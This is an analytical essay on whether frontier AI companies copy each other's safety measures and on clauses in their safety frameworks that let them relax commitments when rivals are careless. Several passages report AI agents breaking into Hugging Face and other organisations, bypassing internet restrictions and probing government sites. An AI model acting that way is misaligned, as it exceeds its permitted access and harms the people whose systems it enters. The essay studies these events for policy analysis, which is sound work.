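A different kind of capture fits the record better, and it involves most of the large developers. The companies wrote the first frameworks, governments used them as the model for the Seoul commitments, and legislators then required documents that the companies already had. The final laws left out the provisions that would have burdened the companies more: outside audits in California and a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases in New York. Anthropic's defenders can fairly answer that neither governor would have signed a stricter law, and that a modest one gives each state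 something to tighten later.

The charge against Anthropic would be harder to dismiss if Congress imposed the waiting period Amodei wants before a developer can use a new model to build the next one. A compulsory delay could affect which company is ahead, while publishing a document barely does. The delay would slow every frontier developer, especially one about to overtake the leader.

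## Whether rivals copy safeguards and restricted releases

Filters, restricted releases and training pauses cost more to copy than a published framework. But since 2025, developers have taken several such steps within months of one another, possibly because they were imitating each other.

Companies may also take similar steps because of a common cause, such as a dangerous ability that several companies' models develop at about the same time, an accident, or government pressure. Imitation is more likely if the follower names the leader, copies details it probably would not have chosen alone, or acts sooner than its own plans required. Companies rarely credit competitors, though, so a follower not naming the leader is only weak evidence against imitation.

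### Safeguards against biological weapons

Anthropic announced its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, as Crouse (2025) reports in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. The safeguards included classifiers, rewards for outsiders who found ways around them, and more than 100 security controls. One control limits how quickly data can leave the computers that hold the model's weights, so Anthropic has time to notice a theft. Anthropic hoped its report on these measures would help other developers build similar ones.

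OpenAI made a similar decision eight weeks later. On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code, and treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry, a level at which OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards before release. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It calls the decision precautionary, as Anthropic had called its own in May. An employee quoted by Fortune (2025) said that releasing the model without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

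But OpenAI already had much of the technology. On 16 April, five weeks before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI (2025) released o3 and o4-mini with a monitor that could block answers about biological and chemical threats. Testers had spent about 1,000 hours trying to get dangerous answers and flagged 309 unsafe conversations. In a simulation, the monitor caught all but four. OpenAI may have learned something from Anthropic's research on classifiers, which came out early that year, but OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* compares the monitor to one the company already used for image generation. OpenAI also said that the July safeguards built on more than a year of its own work. The eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement would have been very little time to build and test them from scratch.

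OpenAI could more easily have copied the decision to act without proof. In April, it had rated o3 below High but warned that its models were close to that level. On 18 June, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) said that the company expected upcoming models to reach High. The post does not mention Anthropic, although Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported the two companies' warnings together.

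ChatGPT agent performed much like o3 on OpenAI's tests, according to *ChatGPT Agent*, a post by the monitoring project AI Lab Watch. If so, higher test scores alone do not explain why OpenAI rated o3 below High in April but treated ChatGPT agent as High in July. Anthropic's example may have been the deciding factor. But OpenAI may have waited until its safeguards were ready, since it had used o3 to find problems in its monitoring and in the work of its human reviewers. It may also have thought that a model able to browse and run code was riskier than its scores suggested.

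The two companies' safeguards differed in ways that suggest separate design work. Anthropic aimed its filters at long, detailed help with weapons rather than single facts, such as the chemical formula of sarin. OpenAI also withheld detailed laboratory help that could serve either a vaccine researcher or an attacker, and planned to give vetted scientists fuller answers. Its system used a fast filter to pick out anything about biology and a slower reasoning model to judge it. Anthropic's newer classifiers, which Cunningham and colleagues described in 2026, also run a check that needs little computing power before one that needs more. If either company copied that arrangement, it was Anthropic, but engineers often order checks this way to save computing power.

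Google followed on 1 August, ten weeks after Anthropic and two after OpenAI. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had beaten its predecessors on every biology and chemistry benchmark shown and had reached an early warning level for weapons of mass destruction. Google DeepMind added safeguards while it studied whether the model had crossed the threshold itself. The company's framework already provided for such warnings, so it did not need a rival's example to act.

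xAI had released Grok 4 in July without a model card, the usual document on a model's tests and safeguards, as Willison pointed out at the time. It published one on 20 August, 90 days after Anthropic's announcement. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company justified its filters for biological and chemical weapons by its own model's abilities. Grok 4 answered 60% to 71% of the questions in a virology test, depending on the version, compared with 22% for human experts.

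Outside pressure could also explain why xAI published its model card, though not necessarily why it built the filters. In July, Fortune (2025) described a safety index that faulted every major developer, including xAI, for lacking a robust safety strategy. The European Union's duties for developers of the most capable models took effect in August, and xAI wrote that the card covered versions available to customers "including in the EU".

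The four companies adopted safeguards of different strength. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, AI Lab Watch judged that OpenAI, and especially Anthropic, had published decent evidence that their filters worked. It also judged that Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its filters and that xAI's claims were dubious, partly because Grok answered direct questions about making sarin. In April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* still described real-time monitoring as something to explore, nine months after OpenAI had applied it to all ChatGPT agent traffic.

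Before May 2025, AI companies had generally said that their models lacked dangerous biological abilities. Within three months, four of them said that their best models might have such abilities. Similar advances in their models are probably the main reason, since each company cited its own tests. Anthropic's example may have made it easier to act on inconclusive results, but later companies could also have followed OpenAI's example. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommended OpenAI's precautionary approach as a model for other developers. Anthropic claimed in February 2026 that other companies had built classifiers similar to its own, but it did not name them.

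### Restricted releases and hacking

OpenAI tried to set an example with a restricted release long before any company had a safety framework. In February 2019 it published only the smallest version of GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, because it feared that people would use the largest version for deception. It released larger versions in stages and the largest in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains the plan. Some other developers did not wait for OpenAI to finish. Two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy of the largest version in August, and Salesforce published a slightly larger model in September.

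Restricted access returned in biology. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) reports that the company said in June 2025 that it was working on fuller access for vetted institutions, and that in April 2026 it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a programme in which OpenAI pays for trusted developers to use the model for work such as detecting epidemics. Anthropic's 2023 policy had also allowed restricted releases to vetted researchers, but biology laboratories already limit who can handle dangerous germs, so OpenAI may not have taken the idea from Anthropic.

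It is hard to say which company acted first on cybersecurity. Google DeepMind found in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an early warning level for help with cyberattacks, so it added safeguards and tested its models more often. That summer, xAI decided that Grok 4's ordinary refusals were enough because AI models were still much worse at hacking than human professionals. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

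Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. This went further than OpenAI's designation, which had not stopped GPT-5.3-Codex from launching. Anthropic may have noticed the designation, but its own measure was different.

OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra look more like a response to Mythos. On 1 September, five months after Anthropic's limited release, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above High. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get its full hacking abilities. Other customers could use Astra, but it refused their advanced cyber requests. This restriction was narrower than Anthropic's, which had covered the whole model.

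OpenAI had reasons of its own for these limits. It had already written in June 2025 that its framework could mean "limiting who can use the model, or turning off certain features". In July 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face, which gave the company direct evidence of what its models could do outside a laboratory. OpenAI may have learned from Mythos that a developer could restrict a leading model without losing its business, but OpenAI's plans and its own accident are enough to explain the decision.

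Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted initial access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). This was four weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra. After Anthropic published its prospectus in late October, thezvi wrote that Argon was still in its evaluation period. Google could have been following the other two companies, but developers also start with a few users when they are short of computing power or still fixing faults. Argon's restricted release is therefore the weakest example of imitation in cybersecurity.

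One company's restricted release can also influence a rival that isn't following its example. While Anthropic withheld Mythos, a competitor with a similar model had less to lose by withholding its own, because customers could not go to Anthropic instead. In the two-firm game, this lowers the cost of copying. The effect had probably faded by September, when Anthropic was selling other advanced models to everyone.

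xAI gave cybersecurity more attention after 2025. The contents list of xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has a section on cyber capabilities and safeguards, including two tests of hacking ability, whereas a year earlier the company had relied on its general refusal policy. Better hacking by xAI's own models would explain the change as easily as its rivals' conduct.

### Outside evaluators

OpenAI most clearly followed Anthropic when it promised to let outsiders examine its work. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside specialists who would work within the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within days that developers needed to "pace the frontier" and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026), but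 he did not promise to admit evaluators.

Of these cases, Altman's pledge has the best evidence of imitation, because he named the commitment he was matching and made his pledge almost immediately. But OpenAI was also under political pressure. Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in just before Amodei published his essay, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026), and promising more outside scrutiny was an obvious way to respond. Anthropic's commitment gave OpenAI a specific promise to make and would have made refusing more embarrassing.

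OpenAI had also worked with outside evaluators. Before releasing o3 in April 2025, it gave early access to METR, two other private testing organisations, and government institutes in the United States and Britain. METR had 15 days and saw only some of OpenAI's test results. According to OpenAI's summary, METR cautioned that testing a finished model can give only limited assurance and that testing during development might give more. METR also investigated the Hugging Face break-in and published its findings in August 2026. Embedded evaluators would extend this work by examining a model during development.

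By contrast, ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied on 15 September that the industry did not need to slow down together. He also pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. Meta may therefore be willing to accept a delay without joining Anthropic's plan. A rival can also praise the leader without changing its own practices.

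Two weeks later Meta, Google, xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House accord, whose terms include an outside auditor for each company. The government's request is a better explanation than Anthropic's example for why Meta and xAI agreed to this. An auditor may have much less access than an evaluator who works inside the company. The accord's effect depends on which auditors the companies appoint and what they let them see.

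Much less is public about what the companies have done since. Thezvi interprets Anthropic's October prospectus as reaffirming its promise on evaluators. Public statements don't make clear whether either company had given an outside evaluator a permanent place by then. OpenAI has clearly copied a commitment, but it has not yet been shown to have copied a practice. Useful evidence would include the evaluators' names, their access to unreleased models and their freedom to publish criticism.

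### The training pauses of summer 2026

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it had paused some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. On 31 August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The order of these announcements might suggest that Anthropic followed OpenAI in slowing down.

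However, each company had its own accidents to deal with. The Hugging Face break-in took place between 11 and 13 July. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Both companies paused the kinds of work that had gone wrong. Anthropic's measures may also have begun before OpenAI announced its own, since they had lasted several weeks.

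OpenAI's accident might still have prompted Anthropic to search its own records, since Anthropic disclosed break-ins from as early as April only after the Hugging Face case became public. If so, Anthropic was learning from a rival's mistake, as an airline might inspect its aircraft after another airline's crash. That kind of learning could make the whole industry safer without any competition over standards.

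In September OpenAI stopped much more of its work with its most capable models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the decision to an agent that bypassed internet restrictions on 20 September. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) connects it to agents that had probed government websites over the summer. Both articles link the decision to the behavior of OpenAI's own systems, not to a competitor's policy.

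Anthropic's six-week delay later in the year looks more like imitation, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. OpenAI had already paused its training twice by then, so if either company was following the other, Anthropic was following OpenAI. But Amodei had publicly argued for a slower pace before OpenAI's September pause, so the delay could also have been his own plan.

### Companies that did not follow

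Many developers have adopted few of these measures. In 2025, AI Lab Watch wrote that companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were "doing basically nothing on safety". This judgement is harsh, and the same post credits xAI with some filters, but the other companies do lag behind those three. OpenAI also warned in its June 2025 post on biology that not all organisations would take the same precautions.

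Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, cannot make users keep a filter on, close the account of someone who keeps asking about weapons, or recall a model if someone later discovers a dangerous ability. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data, a measure OpenAI lists for o3, or they can keep their most capable models closed, though users could then no longer download those models, which is what attracts many of them.

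Open releases continued while the leading closed developers added restrictions. In August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer with open weights, and Zuckerberg called for fewer American barriers to open models (Hindustan Times, 2026, *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*). The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi released its MiMo-V2.6 models openly in September, the same month OpenAI limited access to Astra's hacking abilities (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*).

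These releases do not prove that the companies have rejected the leaders' standards. An open model may be less capable than Mythos or Astra and so not yet need the same restriction. Its developer may also slow down only after catching up, like the rival in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A better test is whether an open-weight developer restricts a model once its own tests show the abilities that led Anthropic or OpenAI to restrict theirs. This is difficult to check if the developer does not publish those results.

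Developers that don't adopt safeguards matter because an attacker needs only one dangerous model. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four months. If that gap held for biology and hacking, filters at the leading companies might delay an attacker by only four months before an open model offered the same help. The delay could be longer for some abilities, and software companies can use it to repair weaknesses, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos. But four months allows much less preparation for a new biological threat.

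### How many cases show imitation

| Case | First mover | Followers and lag | Did a follower credit the first mover? | Best other explanation | Evidence of imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological-weapons safeguards | Anthropic, May 2025 (OpenAI had a blocking monitor in April) | OpenAI, 8 weeks. Google, 10 weeks. xAI, 13 weeks | Apparently not | Models reached similar abilities at about the same time | Some, for the decision to act without proof |
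| Restricted release over hacking | Anthropic, April 2026 | OpenAI, 5 months. Google, nearly 6 months | Apparently not | OpenAI's own framework and accident. Google's reasons are unclear | Weak |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI, within days | Yes, OpenAI pledged to match it | Political pressure after the Hugging Face break-in | Strong for the promise, unclear for the practice |
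| Training pauses | OpenAI, August 2026 | Anthropic, 13 days between announcements | Apparently not | Each company's own accidents | Very weak |

Only one of the four cases clearly shows a rival copying the leader, and so far the evidence shows only a promise. The biological safeguards may be a partial second case, if Anthropic's decision made OpenAI more willing to act on uncertain tests. The other two can be explained without imitation. Four cases are too few to estimate how often developers copy one another, particularly since the same companies appear in several. They do suggest that a rival follows most readily when the leader asks for something specific that the rival can promise at once. None shows a developer accepting a long delay or giving up a profitable release mainly because a competitor had done so.

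## How rivals' conduct loosens a developer's commitments

A careless rival can give a developer a reason to lower its own standards. If a competitor already sells a model that helps people make weapons, a strict filter on a similar model stops few attacks, because an attacker can use the competitor's. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have included some form of this argument in their frameworks. Under these competitor-contingent clauses, the strength of a commitment depends on what rivals do. Anthropic used similar reasoning in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause.

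### Clauses that let a developer relax

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to stay more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. He thought the race to the bottom was speeding up.

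OpenAI was planning for a situation it had not yet faced. In that month's revision of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company judged that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and hacking. OpenAI was still applying the framework when it rated Astra in September 2026, according to its *Path to Astra*, but it does not appear to have used the clause.

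Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework contains a broader condition. The company described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if every relevant developer adopted them. It added that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it did not list steps it would have to take before relaxing a safeguard.

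Anthropic's clause seems to be the oldest of the three. The 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's AI programme threatening imminent global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 Anthropic added a much wider exception in a footnote. If another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk, Anthropic could lower its own requirements, because its models would add little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

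This reversed Anthropic's reasoning in 2023, when it refused to count rivals' models in its tests because it feared a race to the bottom. Yet the opening summary of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, so anyone who read only the summary would have thought the promise unconditional.

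All these clauses depend on marginal risk, the danger that one developer adds to what others are already causing. The test's weakness is that several developers can pass it at once. Suppose a careless company's model creates a 10% yearly chance of a catastrophe, and a second developer would add one percentage point by relaxing its safeguards. The second developer might reasonably call that a small increase. If five developers reason this way and each adds one point, the chance rises to about 15%.

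### How the RSP changed between 2023 and 2026

Some people at Anthropic had presented the original policy as a real commitment to stop. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, defended such policies in *RSPs are pauses done right*. He argued that they improved on a general call to pause AI because they specified what would make a company stop and what would let it resume.

Anthropic then revised the policy several times, and most revisions loosened some requirements and tightened others. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the main changes.

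| Revision | Looser | Stricter | Reason given for loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three, and no fixed sixfold safety margin | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Frequent tests left too little time for better ones, and nobody could yet calculate a precise margin |
| March 2025 | No duty to define the next safety level's tests in advance | A threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups |
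| May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | None | Few employees could steal a model, so they hardly affect the risk |
| February 2026 | No unilateral pledge to pause | Regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases | One company cannot control the risk from the whole industry |

Anthropic presented its first three revisions as lessons from trying to follow its own rules, and did not cite rivals as a reason. Some of the changes came after it had failed to follow those rules. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it doubled the interval between tests. It also admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin, and it dropped the margin. The company thought these lapses posed minimal risk, which seems fair for a delay of three days. But the revisions show that a developer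 can loosen its framework without pressure from competitors.

The timing of the later changes is more awkward. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard eight days before it applied that standard to Claude Opus 4. On 10 February 2026 it wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automated AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later it removed the pledge that could have required a pause at the higher thresholds. This sequence does not prove bad faith, because a company learns which of its rules are impractical mainly by coming close to having to apply them. But Anthropic removed the pledge before having to keep it in the hardest circumstances.

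### Anthropic's reasons

In its February 2026 post, Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Tests of dangerous abilities had given ambiguous results, which made it hard to persuade outsiders that a risk was real. American politics had turned against regulation. And the safeguards required at the highest levels were very hard for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

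None of these reasons is a complaint about a particular rival, and ambiguous tests would be a problem even for a developer with no competitors. Anthropic discusses competition in the policy's introduction, where it argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it loosened its commitment because of what it expected rivals to do.

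Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put more weight on competition when he explained the decision to TIME. He said that Anthropic would help no one by stopping training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense while AI was advancing so fast and competitors were pressing ahead. He denied that the company was giving in to market pressure. Anthropic had just raised money at a high valuation, so it was not in immediate financial trouble, though investors at that valuation expect rapid growth.

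### What Anthropic now promises if rivals are careful

Under the new policy, Anthropic's promise to delay more advanced models depends on its competitors, but it still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever they do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) put the promise to delay in an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". The version in force from July 2026 has three scenarios.

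| Scenario | Trigger | Duty | Must Anthropic delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make such an argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, as needed, until it has matched them |
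| General upleveling | There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it | No |

A "highly capable" model is one that crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. The threshold is crossed if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also crossed if AI progress has doubled in speed or soon will, automation is plausibly responsible for much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if computing power and methods together normally bring a ninefold gain in a year, they would have to bring an 81-fold gain.

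In the first scenario, Anthropic would act much like the leading firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which waits until either safety or its rival catches up. The delay can therefore last no longer than the lead. If Anthropic were three months ahead and needed six months to build adequate safeguards, it would have to wait at most three months and could then continue without them. Amodei's remarks in Mathur suggest that such a short lead is realistic. When the rival catches up in the model, however, the two firms pause together, which Anthropic promises to do only in the second scenario.

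That scenario is demanding because every relevant competitor must have strong safeguards. One careless company is enough to release Anthropic from this promise. Suppose four rivals are close to building a highly capable model, and each has an independent 80% chance of being able to show that it has contained the risk. The chance that all four can do so is only 41%.

The first two scenarios don't cover a close rival that is careless, the case Anthropic was most worried about. In that case, the appendix doesn't require Anthropic to delay, but Anthropic must justify going ahead. If it relies on the argument that rivals would create the danger anyway, it must use its next risk report to compare its safeguards with theirs, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board of directors and the Long-Term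 Benefit Trust must both approve the report. OpenAI's clause has no such approval step, but it requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the careless rival, which Anthropic does not promise to do.

Anthropic also remains free to pause when the appendix does not require it to. It added a sentence in April 2026 to make this clear, and it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. Whoever runs the company at the time would make that decision, as they would if there were no policy.

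### When a rival's evidence is unclear

Suppose Anthropic has trained a highly capable model but cannot yet make a strong argument that it is safe. Its one serious rival has public models that look less capable, but may have a better one that it uses only internally. The rival has also published a safety report with the most important figures blacked out. Anthropic estimates a 40% chance that the rival is far behind, a 35% chance that it is close and careful, and a 25% chance that it is close and careless.

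If the rival is far behind, the first scenario applies and Anthropic must delay. If the rival is close and careful, the second applies and Anthropic must delay until its own safeguards are as good. Anthropic may proceed without waiting only if the rival is close and careless. There is therefore a 75% chance that Anthropic would have to delay if it had full information. But a 40% chance is not "clear evidence" and a 35% chance is not "strong evidence", so neither scenario applies on the information it has. The third does not help, because Anthropic knows too little about the rival's safeguards to say that they are better or what they cost.

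Anthropic is therefore as free when it is unsure about its rival as when it knows the rival is careless. Under the 2025 policy, uncertainty had the opposite effect, because inconclusive tests of Anthropic's own model triggered stronger safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. In this example, a cautious board could still decide to wait.

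Something like this happened in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in a document published with its newest model, Mythos 5.2, the company had said it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic had a "highly capable" model or was about to have one.

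If it was, the first scenario would have required clear evidence that no competitor was close. This would have been hard to show, because Amodei had written in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that AI was starting to speed up its own development "across the industry". The second would have required strong evidence that OpenAI, among others, had contained the risks of its most capable systems, which would also have been hard to show after the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's September pause. Appendix A therefore probably did not require the six-week delay that Anthropic announced at the end of November, and Amodei presented that delay as the company's own choice.

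Outsiders had even less evidence. METR, a research organisation that saw an unredacted copy of Anthropic's August risk report, calculated that the report's figures implied progress at 1.97 times the normal speed, just short of double. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic had removed some of the evidence, including forecasts for future models, from the public version because it "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a sensible precaution in a race, but if every developer hides such evidence from its competitors, none can easily tell whether the conditions for a joint delay exist.

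### The dispute over dropping the pledge

When the revision came out, Holden Karnofsky, who works on safety policy at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, defended it in a post. He thought a rigid promise could have forced the company to choose between stopping alone, which might not have made the world safer, and loosening its definition of an adequate safeguard to carry on. He thought ambitious public goals could keep up the pressure to build safeguards without forcing that choice.

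The second danger he describes is real, because a developer that writes its own tests can persuade itself that it has passed them, and an unrealistic promise gives it a strong reason to do so. Williams and Freund partly agree. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow in practice. They also welcome the risk reports and the roadmap, though both still rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting. They reserve judgement on whether the change will do more good than harm, since that depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

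The argument that stopping alone achieves little is less certain, because it leaves out how a pause would affect everyone else. If rivals continued at full speed, a pause would remove only one source of danger, and Anthropic would lose some ability to study the newest models. But if a leading company stopped training and gave up billions of dollars because its own tests had alarmed it, governments might take the danger more seriously than they would after another report. Anthropic mostly failed to persuade others with its thresholds, but none had ever led it to make a sacrifice on that scale.

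A firm pledge can also influence competitors before anyone has to keep it. In the game with two stable outcomes, a developer commits if it is confident enough that its rival will too. An unconditional pledge could raise that confidence, while one that applies only when everyone else is careful gives rivals less reason to go first. But even an unconditional pledge from Anthropic would not have reassured competitors much if they expected the company to abandon it.

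Some critics had regarded the old pledge as the main reason to trust Anthropic. In a list of complaints relayed by thezvi, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode says the new policy "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop". He also objects that Anthropic's separate compliance framework, written to satisfy state law, has no binding provisions on how the company uses its models internally. If he is right, the law does not replace what the RSP lost, because a model that speeds up AI research can be dangerous before any customer uses it.

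Tech Trenches made a similar objection to Anthropic's separate promise to slow down if every rival did the same, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". The second scenario in Appendix A has this weakness, but the first does not, because it binds Anthropic when it is ahead. The six-week delay at the end of 2026 did not depend on rivals, but Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to resume. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei is prepared to extend the delay if he is dissatisfied with progress on security by January.

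Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft of the new policy, warned in the TIME article that without fixed points at which a developer must stop, the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. He also took the revision as a sign that methods for measuring and reducing the risks were not keeping up with the technology. If so, the old pledge had become difficult to keep because of the same problem that led Anthropic to make it.

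Much of the disagreement is about who will be running Anthropic and its rivals when a dangerous model arrives. Amodei still calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds in his November essay that the company would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. People who trust him to recognise that moment lose little from the new policy, but those who wanted a rule to avoid relying on anyone's judgement have lost most of what the 2023 pledge offered them.

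### Whether rivals followed Anthropic down

Williams and Freund feared that other companies would treat Anthropic's revision as an excuse, but OpenAI does not appear to have done so in the following months. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*, it planned more monitoring, earlier safeguards and stricter conditions for the later stages of training. In a separate document on its legal duties, OpenAI said the framework was still "the foundation" of its approach and that some of its practices went beyond the law. Microsoft's 2026 framework was also broader than its predecessor.

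OpenAI's rewriting should be interpreted with some caution. The company explained that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had first outlined in 2023. Anthropic was in a similar position when it dropped its pledge. At that point, a developer learns a lot about which safeguards work, but also how burdensome its promises will be. Anthropic may change its policy again. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company was considering an update to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models.

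The earlier spread of clauses that let developers relax their commitments in response to rivals is better evidence that competition weakens those commitments. Google DeepMind published its clause less than four months after Anthropic's 2024 footnote, and OpenAI followed two months later. OpenAI's clause is especially similar to Anthropic's, since both apply when a rival lacks comparable safeguards and both require a public acknowledgement. The companies may have copied one another, or each may have seen the same problem. Either way, all three leading developers had allowed themselves to relax their commitments before any of them is known to have needed to.

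Rules that respond to rivals could in principle also raise standards. Under Anthropic's general upleveling scenario, if a competitor found a filter that stopped many more attacks for the same running cost, Anthropic would have to make a serious effort to match it. OpenAI's clause has no equivalent because it covers only less careful rivals. This promise from Anthropic mainly covers inexpensive improvements and never requires a delay, so if a rival held back a profitable model for four months, Anthropic would not have to do the same.

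Amodei believes recruitment creates a stronger upward pressure. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If this is true, a rival may copy a safeguard even when no clause requires it. But Amodei names no company or practice, and he has an obvious interest in the story being believed.

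Better evidence about rivals' conduct would make the conditional promises easier to apply. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any agreement on pace, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by the end of November 2026. If OpenAI and Google also admitted them, and the evaluators could report on safeguards without revealing commercial secrets, Anthropic might be able to tell a careful rival from a careless one. It would then have to match the careful one under Appendix A. But Anthropic would still have no duty to wait if the evaluators found that even one close rival was careless, which is a good reason for Amodei's view that only a law can secure widespread compliance.
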